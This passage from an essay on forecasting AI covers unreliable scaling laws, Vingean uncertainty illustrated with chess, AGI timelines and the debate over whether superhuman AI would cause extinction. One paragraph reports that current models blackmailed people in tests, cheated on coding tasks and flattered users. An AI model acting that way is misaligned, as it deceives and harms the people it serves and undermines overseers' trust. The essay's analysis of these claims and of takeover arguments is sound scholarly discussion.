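Most people want to know whether a model will be able to do arithmetic, write software or give sound medical advice, and these abilities have been harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance on each changed as loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful. Sudden jumps are the hardest of these to forecast, because results from small models give no sign of them.

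The trends also depended on how researchers set up their experiments. On a question-answering test called CoQA, Lourie and colleagues found that one collection of training text looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, one research group found a clean trend and another found an irregular one, partly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answers to choose from.

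We can still infer a lot about a model's abilities from its loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same mixture of text to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design. The curve relating loss to ability differs greatly from task to task, and some curves change direction.

Forecasts failed partly because researchers fitted simple formulas to curves that did not have simple shapes. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a neural network on data from publicly available models and had it extrapolate the results. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of model accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. Failed forecasts therefore do not by themselves show that an ability was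 unpredictable, since a better method might have predicted it fairly well.

Zhang and colleagues studied how well a model can do, given the computing power used for its initial training, once its developers have finished refining it. This is closer to what a planner would want to know. Using results from thousands of models on six benchmarks, they estimated the score on each benchmark that 98% of models with a given amount of computing power would not exceed. They then checked the estimates against models released in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models that stayed within the estimated limit was within two percentage points of 98%.

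That result is weaker than it sounds, because a line drawn far too high would have 100% of models below it and would also be within two points. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises a line for being too far from the scores. On that measure, the estimates based on computing power had about 21% less error than a flat line that ignored computing power, which is a moderate improvement. The newer models they tested all had about the same amounts of computing power as the older ones, so the result does not show that anyone could have predicted the scores of much larger models.

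The clearest failure was on difficult mathematics. Newer models kept doing better than Zhang and colleagues had predicted from older models with the same computing power, especially in the earliest comparison. The researchers note that a new training method would have this effect, because it lets developers get more out of the same computation. The forecast depended on people continuing to build models in the same way, and it failed because they didn't, not because of irreducibility or chaos.

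The same obstacle was much worse for people in 2010. Zhang and colleagues were looking a few months ahead at systems of a familiar type, with thousands of examples to learn from, while anyone writing about AGI in 2010 had no examples and did not know what type of system it would be. The commenter had good reason to doubt early forecasts, but that reason was a lack of evidence, which, unlike complexity, can be remedied.

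The argument from complexity supports the claim, in the earlier table of five, that nobody can foresee in detail how an AGI will work. Nobody should expect to work out in advance everything that an AGI will say or do, so a plan for a safe AGI should not depend on doing so. The argument does not support the stronger claims above that one in the table, because people have made useful predictions about automata, gases and language models without foreseeing their details. It also does not help a forecaster find out which features of an AGI will be predictable. Whether the system's goals are good for people might be a large and stable feature, like the pressure of a gas, or it might depend on small accidents of training, like the path of the ball.

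## Expecting to be surprised by a more capable agent

In 2010 the replier thought an AI would clearly surprise people, but that claim is of little use if it holds equally for good and ignorant forecasters. It becomes more useful when people know what the agent is trying to do and how good it is at it. An ordinary chess player facing a world champion expects to misjudge the champion's moves and to lose. Expecting to lose is a definite prediction that could turn out wrong.

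The idea goes back to a problem in writing fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought of following the story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a passage quoted in *Vinge's Law*, Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once there are intelligences greater than our own. He thought that Mark Twain could have predicted television but that a dog never could.

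Novelists can get round the problem by spending months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds, choosing only puzzles they know how to solve, or deciding that a clever-sounding plan succeeds. Someone forecasting a real AI can't choose the problems it will face or decide which of its plans will work.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI safety, turns the remark into a rule about real agents. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The rule rests on the same reasoning as Yampolskiy's proof and also covers only prediction without a machine's help. One reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict every move correctly, but that person would only be doing the machine's work very slowly. A character in Yudkowsky's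 short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) adds that an immortal person could work through a language model the same way and still not understand what it was reasoning about.

### Unsure of the moves, fairly sure of the result

In two posts from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that something can be said about a greater intelligence, although Vinge's remark seems to rule this out. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, published on 24 October, he contrasts the unpredictability of an intelligent agent with the noise of a random number generator. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. A weak player can only guess at the best move in each position, and makes the same guess whether Kasparov or Mr. G is about to move. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore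 changes only the weak player's forecast of who will win.

In the post's other example, a friend offers a visitor a lift to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. The visitor needs to believe that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the city, but doesn't need to know where in the city the trip begins.

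We can measure the difference with entropy, the average surprisal a forecaster expects. If a chess position has 30 legal moves and an onlooker thinks them all equally likely, the onlooker's uncertainty is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the champion makes 40 moves in a game, with 30 equally likely choices each time, the total is nearly 200 bits.

Uncertainty about the result depends on the gap in skill, which chess players measure with Elo ratings. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

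1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If we ignore draws, this is the chance of winning.

| Elo gap | Stronger player's chance of winning | Uncertainty about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 100 | 64% | 0.94 bits |
| 200 | 76% | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 91% | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 99% | 0.08 bits |

Comparing 4.9 bits with 0.08 is slightly misleading, because a position has 30 possible moves and a game without draws has only two possible results, so even someone who knew nothing about the players would have only 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. A fairer measure is how much uncertainty the onlooker loses by learning who is playing. With an 800-point gap, that is 92% of the uncertainty about the result and none of the uncertainty about the next move. An onlooker who knows more chess can narrow down the moves as well. One who divides 90% of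 the probability equally among five sensible moves, and the other 10% equally among the remaining 25, still has about 3.0 bits of uncertainty about the next move.

The table also shows that the predictability of a result depends on the gap between the players, not on how strong they are. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5, about the score expected from a gap of 60 rating points. Nobody who knew their strengths could have been confident about any single game, although either would have easily beaten a club player. An AGI that only roughly matches people, as the definition requires, would be as closely matched with them as Deep Blue was with Kasparov, so the confident form of the prediction applies only to systems well beyond human level.

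### The same forecast for two different players

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind. As an agent becomes more capable, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. The entry shows what is peculiar about this with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. In each position, an opponent of Deep Blue assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the opponent expects to do much better against RandomBlue.

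Suppose that in every position the opponent gives a total probability of 2% to moves that seem to throw away a piece for nothing, and that this figure is calibrated, so Deep Blue plays such a move about once in 50 turns. Over 40 moves, Deep Blue and RandomBlue each have a 1 − 0.98^40 = 55% chance of playing at least one. If RandomBlue plays one, it is usually a real blunder, and the opponent can expect to win sooner. Deep Blue plays one only when its search has rated the move above every other, so the opponent has most likely missed something, such as a forced win for Deep Blue several moves later, and is in more trouble than it seemed.

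A human opponent can give the same probabilities for Deep Blue's and RandomBlue's moves and still expect different results, because people cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. They know that Deep Blue chooses moves because those moves lead to wins, but a list of probabilities for the next move leaves out that knowledge. With unlimited computing power, the opponent would know Deep Blue's move in each position and give it a probability of 100%. RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue, and the opponent would expect the same result from both.

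RandomBlue helps to answer a reader's objection to the airport example in *Belief in Intelligence*. The reader pointed out that everyone knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, however unpredictable its path, and that this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another reader replied that one can predict where the ball will end up from the probabilities of each bounce alone. To predict that Kasparov will win, one has to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probabilities of his moves.

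Another comment compares Kasparov to a thermostat. If someone sets it to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. On this view, it isn't strange to know a result without knowing the actions, because every control system does whatever will produce the result. The comment is right, and it shows that a result can be predicted this way even if the agent has little intelligence. But the uncertainty has a different source in the two cases. Anyone who can see the thermometer knows what the thermostat will do next, whereas a weak player can see the whole chessboard and still not know what Kasparov will do.

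### What the inference needs

We can confidently forecast Deep Blue's result only if we know its goal, we have evidence of its skill, and the domain is rich enough for skill to matter. AGI meets some of these conditions better than others.

It is easiest to grant that the domain leaves room for surprise. In noughts and crosses, many people already know the best play, so even a superintelligence could not surprise them, and the game would be a draw. In a fair lottery, no amount of skill helps. The real world offers far more scope than noughts and crosses, but some people doubt that anything could do much better in it than humans. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of them through Mr. Humman, a club player who believes that he has learned every important idea in chess and that stronger players are merely faster. He believes the same about human intelligence. Another character replies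 that his arguments would also prove people no cleverer than squirrels, and that a brain that runs on 20 watts and has to fit through a woman's hips at birth is unlikely to be the best possible.

The reply argues convincingly that there is room for greater ability, but it doesn't show how much that ability would achieve. The visiting chess master in the same story says that one player can be simply better than another because chess is a small world, and that outside chess Mr. Humman must know many things the master doesn't. Elo ratings work because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third. Nobody has shown that a single scale like this could rank people and AIs across everything they might compete over.

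Evidence of an agent's skill has to come from its record, not from surprising behaviour, and an AGI that nobody has built has no record. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI may be unpredictable because it searches among options that people find hard to consider, even if it is less competent than a person overall. Suppose that strong chess players make a bizarre-looking move 2% of the time and weak ones 20%. If someone thinks an unknown opponent has a 50% chance of being strong, one bizarre move should reduce that to 9%. If the opponent's record had already raised the chance to 99.9%, the same move reduces it only to 99%, and is a reason to look for a trap. Before anyone has tested an AGI, its odd behaviour could be a sign of either brilliance or incompetence.

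Knowing the goal is the hardest requirement. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win at chess, but Yampolskiy notes that people may know a real system's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. A future AI may also have no single goal. It might do whatever each of its users asks, follow rules that have nothing to do with outcomes, or have several conflicting drives, as people do. A chess game has two players and a final position, and the rules define winning. Anyone who predicts that an AGI will "win" has to specify its opponent and what it would win.

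Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer that people will create the first superintelligence, so its values will probably be ones that influential people hold at the time. A forecaster could list the plausible values, work out what the world would look like if each prevailed, and predict that the world will settle into one of these states. Ten equally likely states would leave 3.3 bits of uncertainty, which is much better than knowing nothing. But this assumes that the builders can give the system the values they intend, and the debate over Friendly AI was largely about whether they can.

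Some predictions don't require knowing the agent's goal. A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggests using those laws to exclude some futures. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine containing superconducting cables. An engineer who found it could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. The thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with different goals would want many of the same means, is based on this reasoning.

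A system without a single goal can also be predictable one task at a time. Someone who asks a capable AI to repair a program can expect the program to work afterwards without knowing which lines the AI will change. They would need to know much more about the AI to predict what it will do when nobody has given it a task, or when two people have given it conflicting ones.

### Surprise at what people build

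The chess argument concerns the moves of an agent that the forecaster has already identified. Deep Blue's programmers had its code and knew what it was for. In 2010, people did not know whether AGI would come from a program that searches through possible actions, a simulation of a brain, or a network trained on text. Someone who prepares for a chess champion and loses to an unforeseen sacrifice still had the right picture of the opponent. Vingean uncertainty excuses that surprise, but it does not excuse being surprised by the kind of system that people build.

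In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this sort of complaint about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are well known for arguing that AI threatens human survival. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or how easy it would be to make AI with today's abilities behave in a friendly way. If that is right, pointing out that chess champions make surprising moves would not answer the complaint.

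One could try to extend the chess argument by treating the AI industry as the agent. Companies want to sell capable systems and are good at building them, so a forecaster might expect useful abilities to arrive by some unforeseen route. An unexpected design would then resemble an unexpected move by Deep Blue, because the developers presumably found it better than the alternatives. This is a reason to expect capable AI without knowing how it will work. But it is little help in predicting the system's goals unless developers are as good at choosing goals as they are at increasing ability.

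### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they do not claim to know when or how. The book includes a story about an AI that causes human extinction, but they write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story isn't a prediction. Another page, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones, such as dates. For example, the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

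Computer chess is a similar case. *Chess and Informatics* records that in 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. Levy won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4.5 to 1.5. McCarthy and Newell were right that computers would become good enough to beat him, but they expected it too soon.

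Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All*, picks out a strong passage from the book's introduction, which uses an ice cube in a glass of hot water to explain why some predictions are easy. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will certainly melt, because almost every path the molecules could take leads there. The argument about chess is different because Kasparov wins by steering towards a goal, whereas the ice melts without anything steering it.

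The difference matters because Yudkowsky and Soares also write, in a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict". If so, nobody can forecast the outcome from the AI's goal, as one can with Kasparov, who is known to want to win. The prediction of extinction then has to work like the prediction that an ice cube will melt, so almost every goal an AI might acquire would have to lead to extinction. Physicists can calculate what share of molecular arrangements are liquid, but nobody has a comparable measure for the goals of AI systems, and developers do not choose those goals at random. Barnett and colleagues compare the argument to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, on the grounds that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since people know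 far more about the motives of coworkers than about those of neural networks, but it shows that counting possible motives proves little.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that a theory of how AI training works is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems. People who know how something will end can usually predict some of what happens before then. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month.

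The standard examples of predictable endings support this reply. Nobody can say in which second a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about 1 in 10^18. We can also predict that about 500 out of 1,000 such atoms will be left after one minute. Similarly, someone who expects Deep Blue to beat a club player should expect strong players to prefer Deep Blue's position by the middle of the game.

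It is sometimes possible to predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Leonardo da Vinci expected people to fly because birds do. But a prediction that something is possible claims much less than a prediction of what it will do. Someone who says only that superhuman AI is possible doesn't need to forecast anything about next year's models. The claim that such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone depends on a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals. Developers are training AI systems now, so it is reasonable to ask what the theory implies about them.

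Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence includes present models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users, which they regard as what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices and fit a theory of human-like drives better. An observation can separate two theories only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If there is a 60% chance under both that some models will cheat, finding that some do leaves the odds between the theories unchanged. Politeness that developers have trained into a model does not help to separate them either, because both sides would expect it. If the two sides make the same predictions about everything observable before superintelligence arrives, neither the critics' optimism nor the book's pessimism has been tested.

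They do seem to disagree about how far the usual way of making technology safe will work. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them, and they expect this to continue through many intermediate levels of ability. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a point at which an AI becomes too powerful to correct, after which methods tested only on weaker systems must work the first time. A Lawfare review lists three open questions on which the book's thesis depends, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. A long run of successful fixes would support Barnett and colleagues' view, but it would be weaker evidence to anyone who expects such a point, because every fix would have come before it.

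## What it means for an invention to be far away

One of the replier's restatements in 2010 was that AI might be so far off on the "tech-tree" that its designers should ignore what current researchers predict. Whether that follows depends on what "far off" means. It can refer to the years until somebody builds a thing, the inventions still needed, or the ideas nobody has had yet, and one of these numbers can be large while another is small. A bridge may be thirty years away because there is no money for it, even though engineers could design every part today. AGI may instead be held up by a missing idea. The physicist David Deutsch wrote in *Aeon* in 2012 that a single idea might separate people from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Somebody could have such an idea next week or in two centuries.

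The number of missing pieces affects how likely an invention is to arrive soon, even when the average wait is the same. Suppose one invention lacks a single idea, and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody has it. The average wait is 20 years, but the chance of getting there within five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Another invention lacks five pieces, which people must find in order and at most one a year, with a 25% chance each year of finding the next. The average wait is also 5 × 4 = 20 years, but the chance of finishing within five is 0.25^5, or about 1 in 1,000. Anyone planning for the next five years would therefore want to know how many pieces are missing as well as the average wait.

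### A tree that people can draw only afterwards

A player of a strategy game can see the whole technology tree from the first turn, and so knows which inventions are still missing. Inventors have to work out the tree as they go, and they often get it wrong. The Wright brothers designed their first gliders from published tables of air pressure on wings, and anyone listing the requirements for an aeroplane in 1900 would have counted reliable tables as already available. According to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, two years of experiments convinced the brothers that the tables were useless for designing an aeroplane. They built a small wind tunnel in 1901, tested more than a hundred surfaces in it that winter, and tabulated the results for about fifty.

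An invention may also have several possible sets of prerequisites. Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that pessimists fix on one route and treat every step of it as necessary, when an invention needs only one route to work. If a route has five steps, each with a 50% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that all five succeed is 3%. With ten such routes that share no steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.5^5)^10, or 27%. But if the ten routes share four steps and differ only in the last, the chance is just 6%, because one failure among the shared steps blocks them all. A forecaster therefore has to know how much the routes overlap, which requires a good map of the prerequisites.

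Most people who wrote about AGI in 2010 did not expect developers to take the route they did. The Irrationality Game player who doubted that Google was working on AGI treated the company's statistical methods as a different line of research. The general-purpose models of 2026 come from that line of research and are neural networks trained on increasing amounts of text and computing power.

The branch of research that led to today's language models was hard to recognise even shortly beforehand. A reader called Sarah, commenting on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), thought that strong AI would need new theory and not just larger versions of existing algorithms. Neural networks seemed to Sarah to recognise patterns without forming concepts, and they were very weak at applying what they had learned from one problem to another. A few months earlier,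 Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Sarah may have been right that some new ideas were still missing, and developers have added several since, but scaling went much further than Sarah's view suggested.

### Popper's argument against predicting discoveries

Perhaps people can't draw the tree in advance for logical reasons, and not just because of bad luck. The philosopher Karl Popper argued something like this in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that social scientists can predict history by finding its laws.

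1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such predictions, has the wrong aim.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Popper's reason for it is that people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. A physicist who tried in 1900 to predict the content of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity would have had to work out the theory, and would then have discovered it in 1900. Popper also held that no person or calculating machine can predict its own future results, and that a society of such predictors cannot do so either.

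Deutsch built on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation of how the world works, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. In Deutsch's example, people in 1900 gave nuclear power and the internet no probability at all, not even a low one, because they had not conceived of them.

The argument holds for the content of a discovery, which limited what anyone could write about AGI in 2010. But people can predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. A locksmith who tries one three-digit combination a minute can say beforehand that the safe will open within 1,000 minutes, without knowing the number. The locksmith has a complete list of candidates, but nobody has such a list of ways to build a mind, so the example doesn't give AGI a date. It does show that predicting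 a date for a discovery isn't contradictory.

The argument is also compatible with Nielsen's suggestion of using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Whatever people discover, no heat engine will beat the limit on efficiency that physicists derived from Sadi Carnot's work of 1824. Deutsch applies similar reasoning to AGI itself in his 2012 essay, arguing that it must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process, including those in a brain. Popper also wrote that the argument does not rule out predicting what will happen under given conditions.

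One group can still predict what another will learn. The physicists who tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 had a good idea of what newspaper readers would discover in August. The date of the bomb's arrival was much harder for everyone else to guess.

### Three quantities and one date

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, explains what a forecaster would need in order to put a date on AGI:

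- the computing power available each year, which has grown steadily enough to plot on a graph;
- how much people know about making AI, which is far harder to measure;
- an unknown function that links the two, by giving the computing power that AGI requires at each level of knowledge.

In symbols, if *C*(*t*) is the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) is the state of knowledge and *R*(*K*) is the power required, AGI becomes possible in the first year when

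*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)).

Even a perfect forecast of *C* would still leave the year uncertain. If computing power doubles every year, each factor of ten in *R* moves the date by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years. An estimate of *R* that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction therefore gives a 13-year window for AGI, and one that could be wrong by a factor of a million gives a 40-year window. Doubt about how fast knowledge will grow would widen the window further.

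Yudkowsky's illustration is an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) estimated that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and they reached it in 2008. In the dialogue he also expects strong AI by about 2010, which several readers called unfair. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took the book to predict strong AI somewhere around 2010 to 2030, with wide margins of error. His reading is fairer to Moravec but does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, since a graph of hardware speeds doesn't show when AGI will arrive on either reading.

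In other comments on Yudkowsky's essay, readers questioned whether the three quantities deserve equal attention. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the human effort put into AI by only a few, and that people who try to separate their effects credit hardware with more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, was not persuaded and asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on any computer, however large.

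Chess gives some evidence that both hardware and software matter. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than 1,000. But software looks more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program hardly improves with more computing power. The relative importance of hardware and software therefore depends on the level of play.

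Someone who doesn't know one of the factors can't predict the date, but can still make other claims. In the same essay, Yudkowsky is confident that people could build a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than a brain uses. His reasons are that neurons are slow and imprecise, and that evolution has had little time to make general intelligence efficient. This claim concerns how low *R* can go, and someone could accept it without having an opinion about the year.

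The economist David Friedman makes a simpler division in Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018). Human-level AI needs a computer about as powerful as a brain and a program to run on it. He was answering the law professor Ryan Calo, who had put AI "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all of human cognition. A hardware trend can justify expecting the computer by a certain decade, but Calo had no comparable trend to justify putting the program at least a century away.

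### Far away until the last moment

In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues that AGI will look distant to most experts until just before it arrives. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expects no such signal for AGI, because he thinks people will be able to dispute every sign.

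The argument about distance is separate from the one about embarrassment. A researcher who doesn't see how to build something feels the same fifty years before its invention as two years before. The date depends on the people who know the most, not on the average expert. Tools also improve quickly. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

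Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had worked out what this implied. At a conference he asked a panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One chose a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% or 60%. A few months later researchers made an unexpected breakthrough on the test, though it fell short of 80%. When Yudkowsky wrote about the exchange, the prediction had a year left to run and had not yet been proved wrong.

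Yudkowsky's historical evidence includes Wilbur Wright's supposed statement in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, reproduced by Aviation Quotations, in which he added that the mistake had put him off all prediction. The number is unreliable. In another of Wilbur's recollections, on a history page from Mississippi State University, he had predicted that people would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered "a thousand years", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, suggests that Wilbur may have invented or embellished the story, or had merely been venting frustration.

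Wilbur's gloom seems to have been real. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the brothers as almost ready to give up in 1901, until the engineer Octave Chanute invited them to speak in Chicago. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) records that lecture, which Chanute introduced by saying that engineers had until recently "fought shy" of aerial navigation. Wilbur was badly wrong about when people would fly, but he had not concluded that flight was impossible. In a 1909 deposition, printed in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, he explained that the brothers had come to believe in human flight because animals with thousands of very different bodies could fly.

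The Fermi case comes from Leo Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Early in 1939 Szilard suspected that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, which might allow a chain reaction and a bomb. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Enrico Fermi to keep the matter secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and then put the chance at ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi oversaw the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942.

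Yudkowsky presents Fermi's 10% estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. But one in ten such doubts should turn out wrong, and Fermi had thought of the possibility independently and was setting up an experiment. On 3 March, about a month after the conversation, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Aird concludes that Fermi communicated badly but may not have forecast badly. One reader replied that this does not reassure the public, who hear "remote" either way, and that even a well-judged 10% shows how little of the decisive information Fermi had four years before the event.

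Szilard's own story in *The Intellectual Migration* is a better example. He conceived of a chain reaction in 1933 and then looked for an element that could sustain one. After experiments on indium failed, he abandoned the idea, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application. Within weeks he heard about the fission of uranium, and on 26 January 1939 he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram. Dated letters document this change of mind, and Szilard was the idea's keenest supporter. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* omits this episode, going from 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" in one sentence.

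Ernest Rutherford is a weaker example. He dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, but Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* records that he was speaking of the means and knowledge then available, and he was right about those.

Aird's more general objection is that nobody picked these cases at random. If experts had called 1,000 inventions impossible or distant and been right about 99% of them, an essayist could still choose from ten failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches AI forecasting, replied that the relevant pool may be small. If flight and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important inventions, at least 2% of such inventions took almost the whole world by surprise. That is enough to make complacency unwise, though it falls well short of showing that experts are usually surprised.

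In another reply, a researcher called Scott at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, questions whether the experts made a mistake at all. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even immediately before the 1 comes up. Wilbur and Szilard may have been in this position. If so, their forecasts could have been calibrated, but they had no resolution, because they were the same in the last year as in the first.

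The die is a good model for an invention that lacks one unforeseen idea, such as the chain reaction before anyone knew of fission. It is a poor model for an invention that lacks five known pieces, because the expected wait falls each time somebody supplies one. The few people who understood fission got that kind of warning. Szilard saw at once what it might mean, four years before the first reactor ran. How much notice people will get of AGI therefore depends on what is missing, and Yudkowsky says they are unlikely to know this until all the pieces have been found.

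### A disputed distance in mathematics

The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody had proved it by 3 December 2026. After a run of AI results in the field, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post on 25 November 2026 that he had a gut feeling, "for the first time ever", that a proof is not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" (December 2026), Fortnow stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

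A proof needs no factories or rare materials, so the distance to one consists almost entirely of missing ideas. Fortnow sees no approach that would work, but Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of evidence because the problem would feel the same two years before a proof as fifty. Fortnow's stronger evidence is that since the 1970s theorists have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle the question, though these results don't show which method would. Aaronson relies on the recent pace of results. His feeling that a proof is not far is some evidence because it is new, and a feeling that never changed would carry no information. But it is a single change in a judgment whose accuracy hasn't been tested, so it is weak evidence. Fortnow's prediction at least has a deadline, while "not far" could be maintained through any number of years without a proof.

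An outsider can't get a date from these two experts, but computer scientists can still say many useful things about the problem. They know that a fast, practical method for solving all NP problems would break most of the encryption in use, so people who design secure systems know what they are assuming. None of this depends on when a proof will come or what it will show. Similarly, Yudkowsky writes in the 2017 essay that people can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of an invention, whenever it comes, but can rarely time it with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

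An early idea about AGI is less likely to stay relevant the more future inventions it depends on. If each of ten inventions independently has a 10% chance of making the idea irrelevant, the chance that it survives all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. A designer should discount such an idea heavily, but need not ignore it. This discount does not apply to ideas that don't depend on future inventions.

A long wait is not in itself a reason to put off preparing. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Unlike the spaceship's landing, AGI has no known date, which makes preparation harder to schedule but also means that nobody can be sure of having thirty years.

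## Useful knowledge that came before the technology

The first commenter compared people who study AI to a 19th-century forecaster trying to predict the following week's weather, and expected no useful information for a few lifetimes. The commenter was roughly right about forecasts for a week ahead, since the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts only began issuing forecasts of up to ten days in 1979. But the British government issued its first public forecasts in 1861, and sailors had a use for them even though they covered a much shorter period.

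### Storm warnings without a theory of storms

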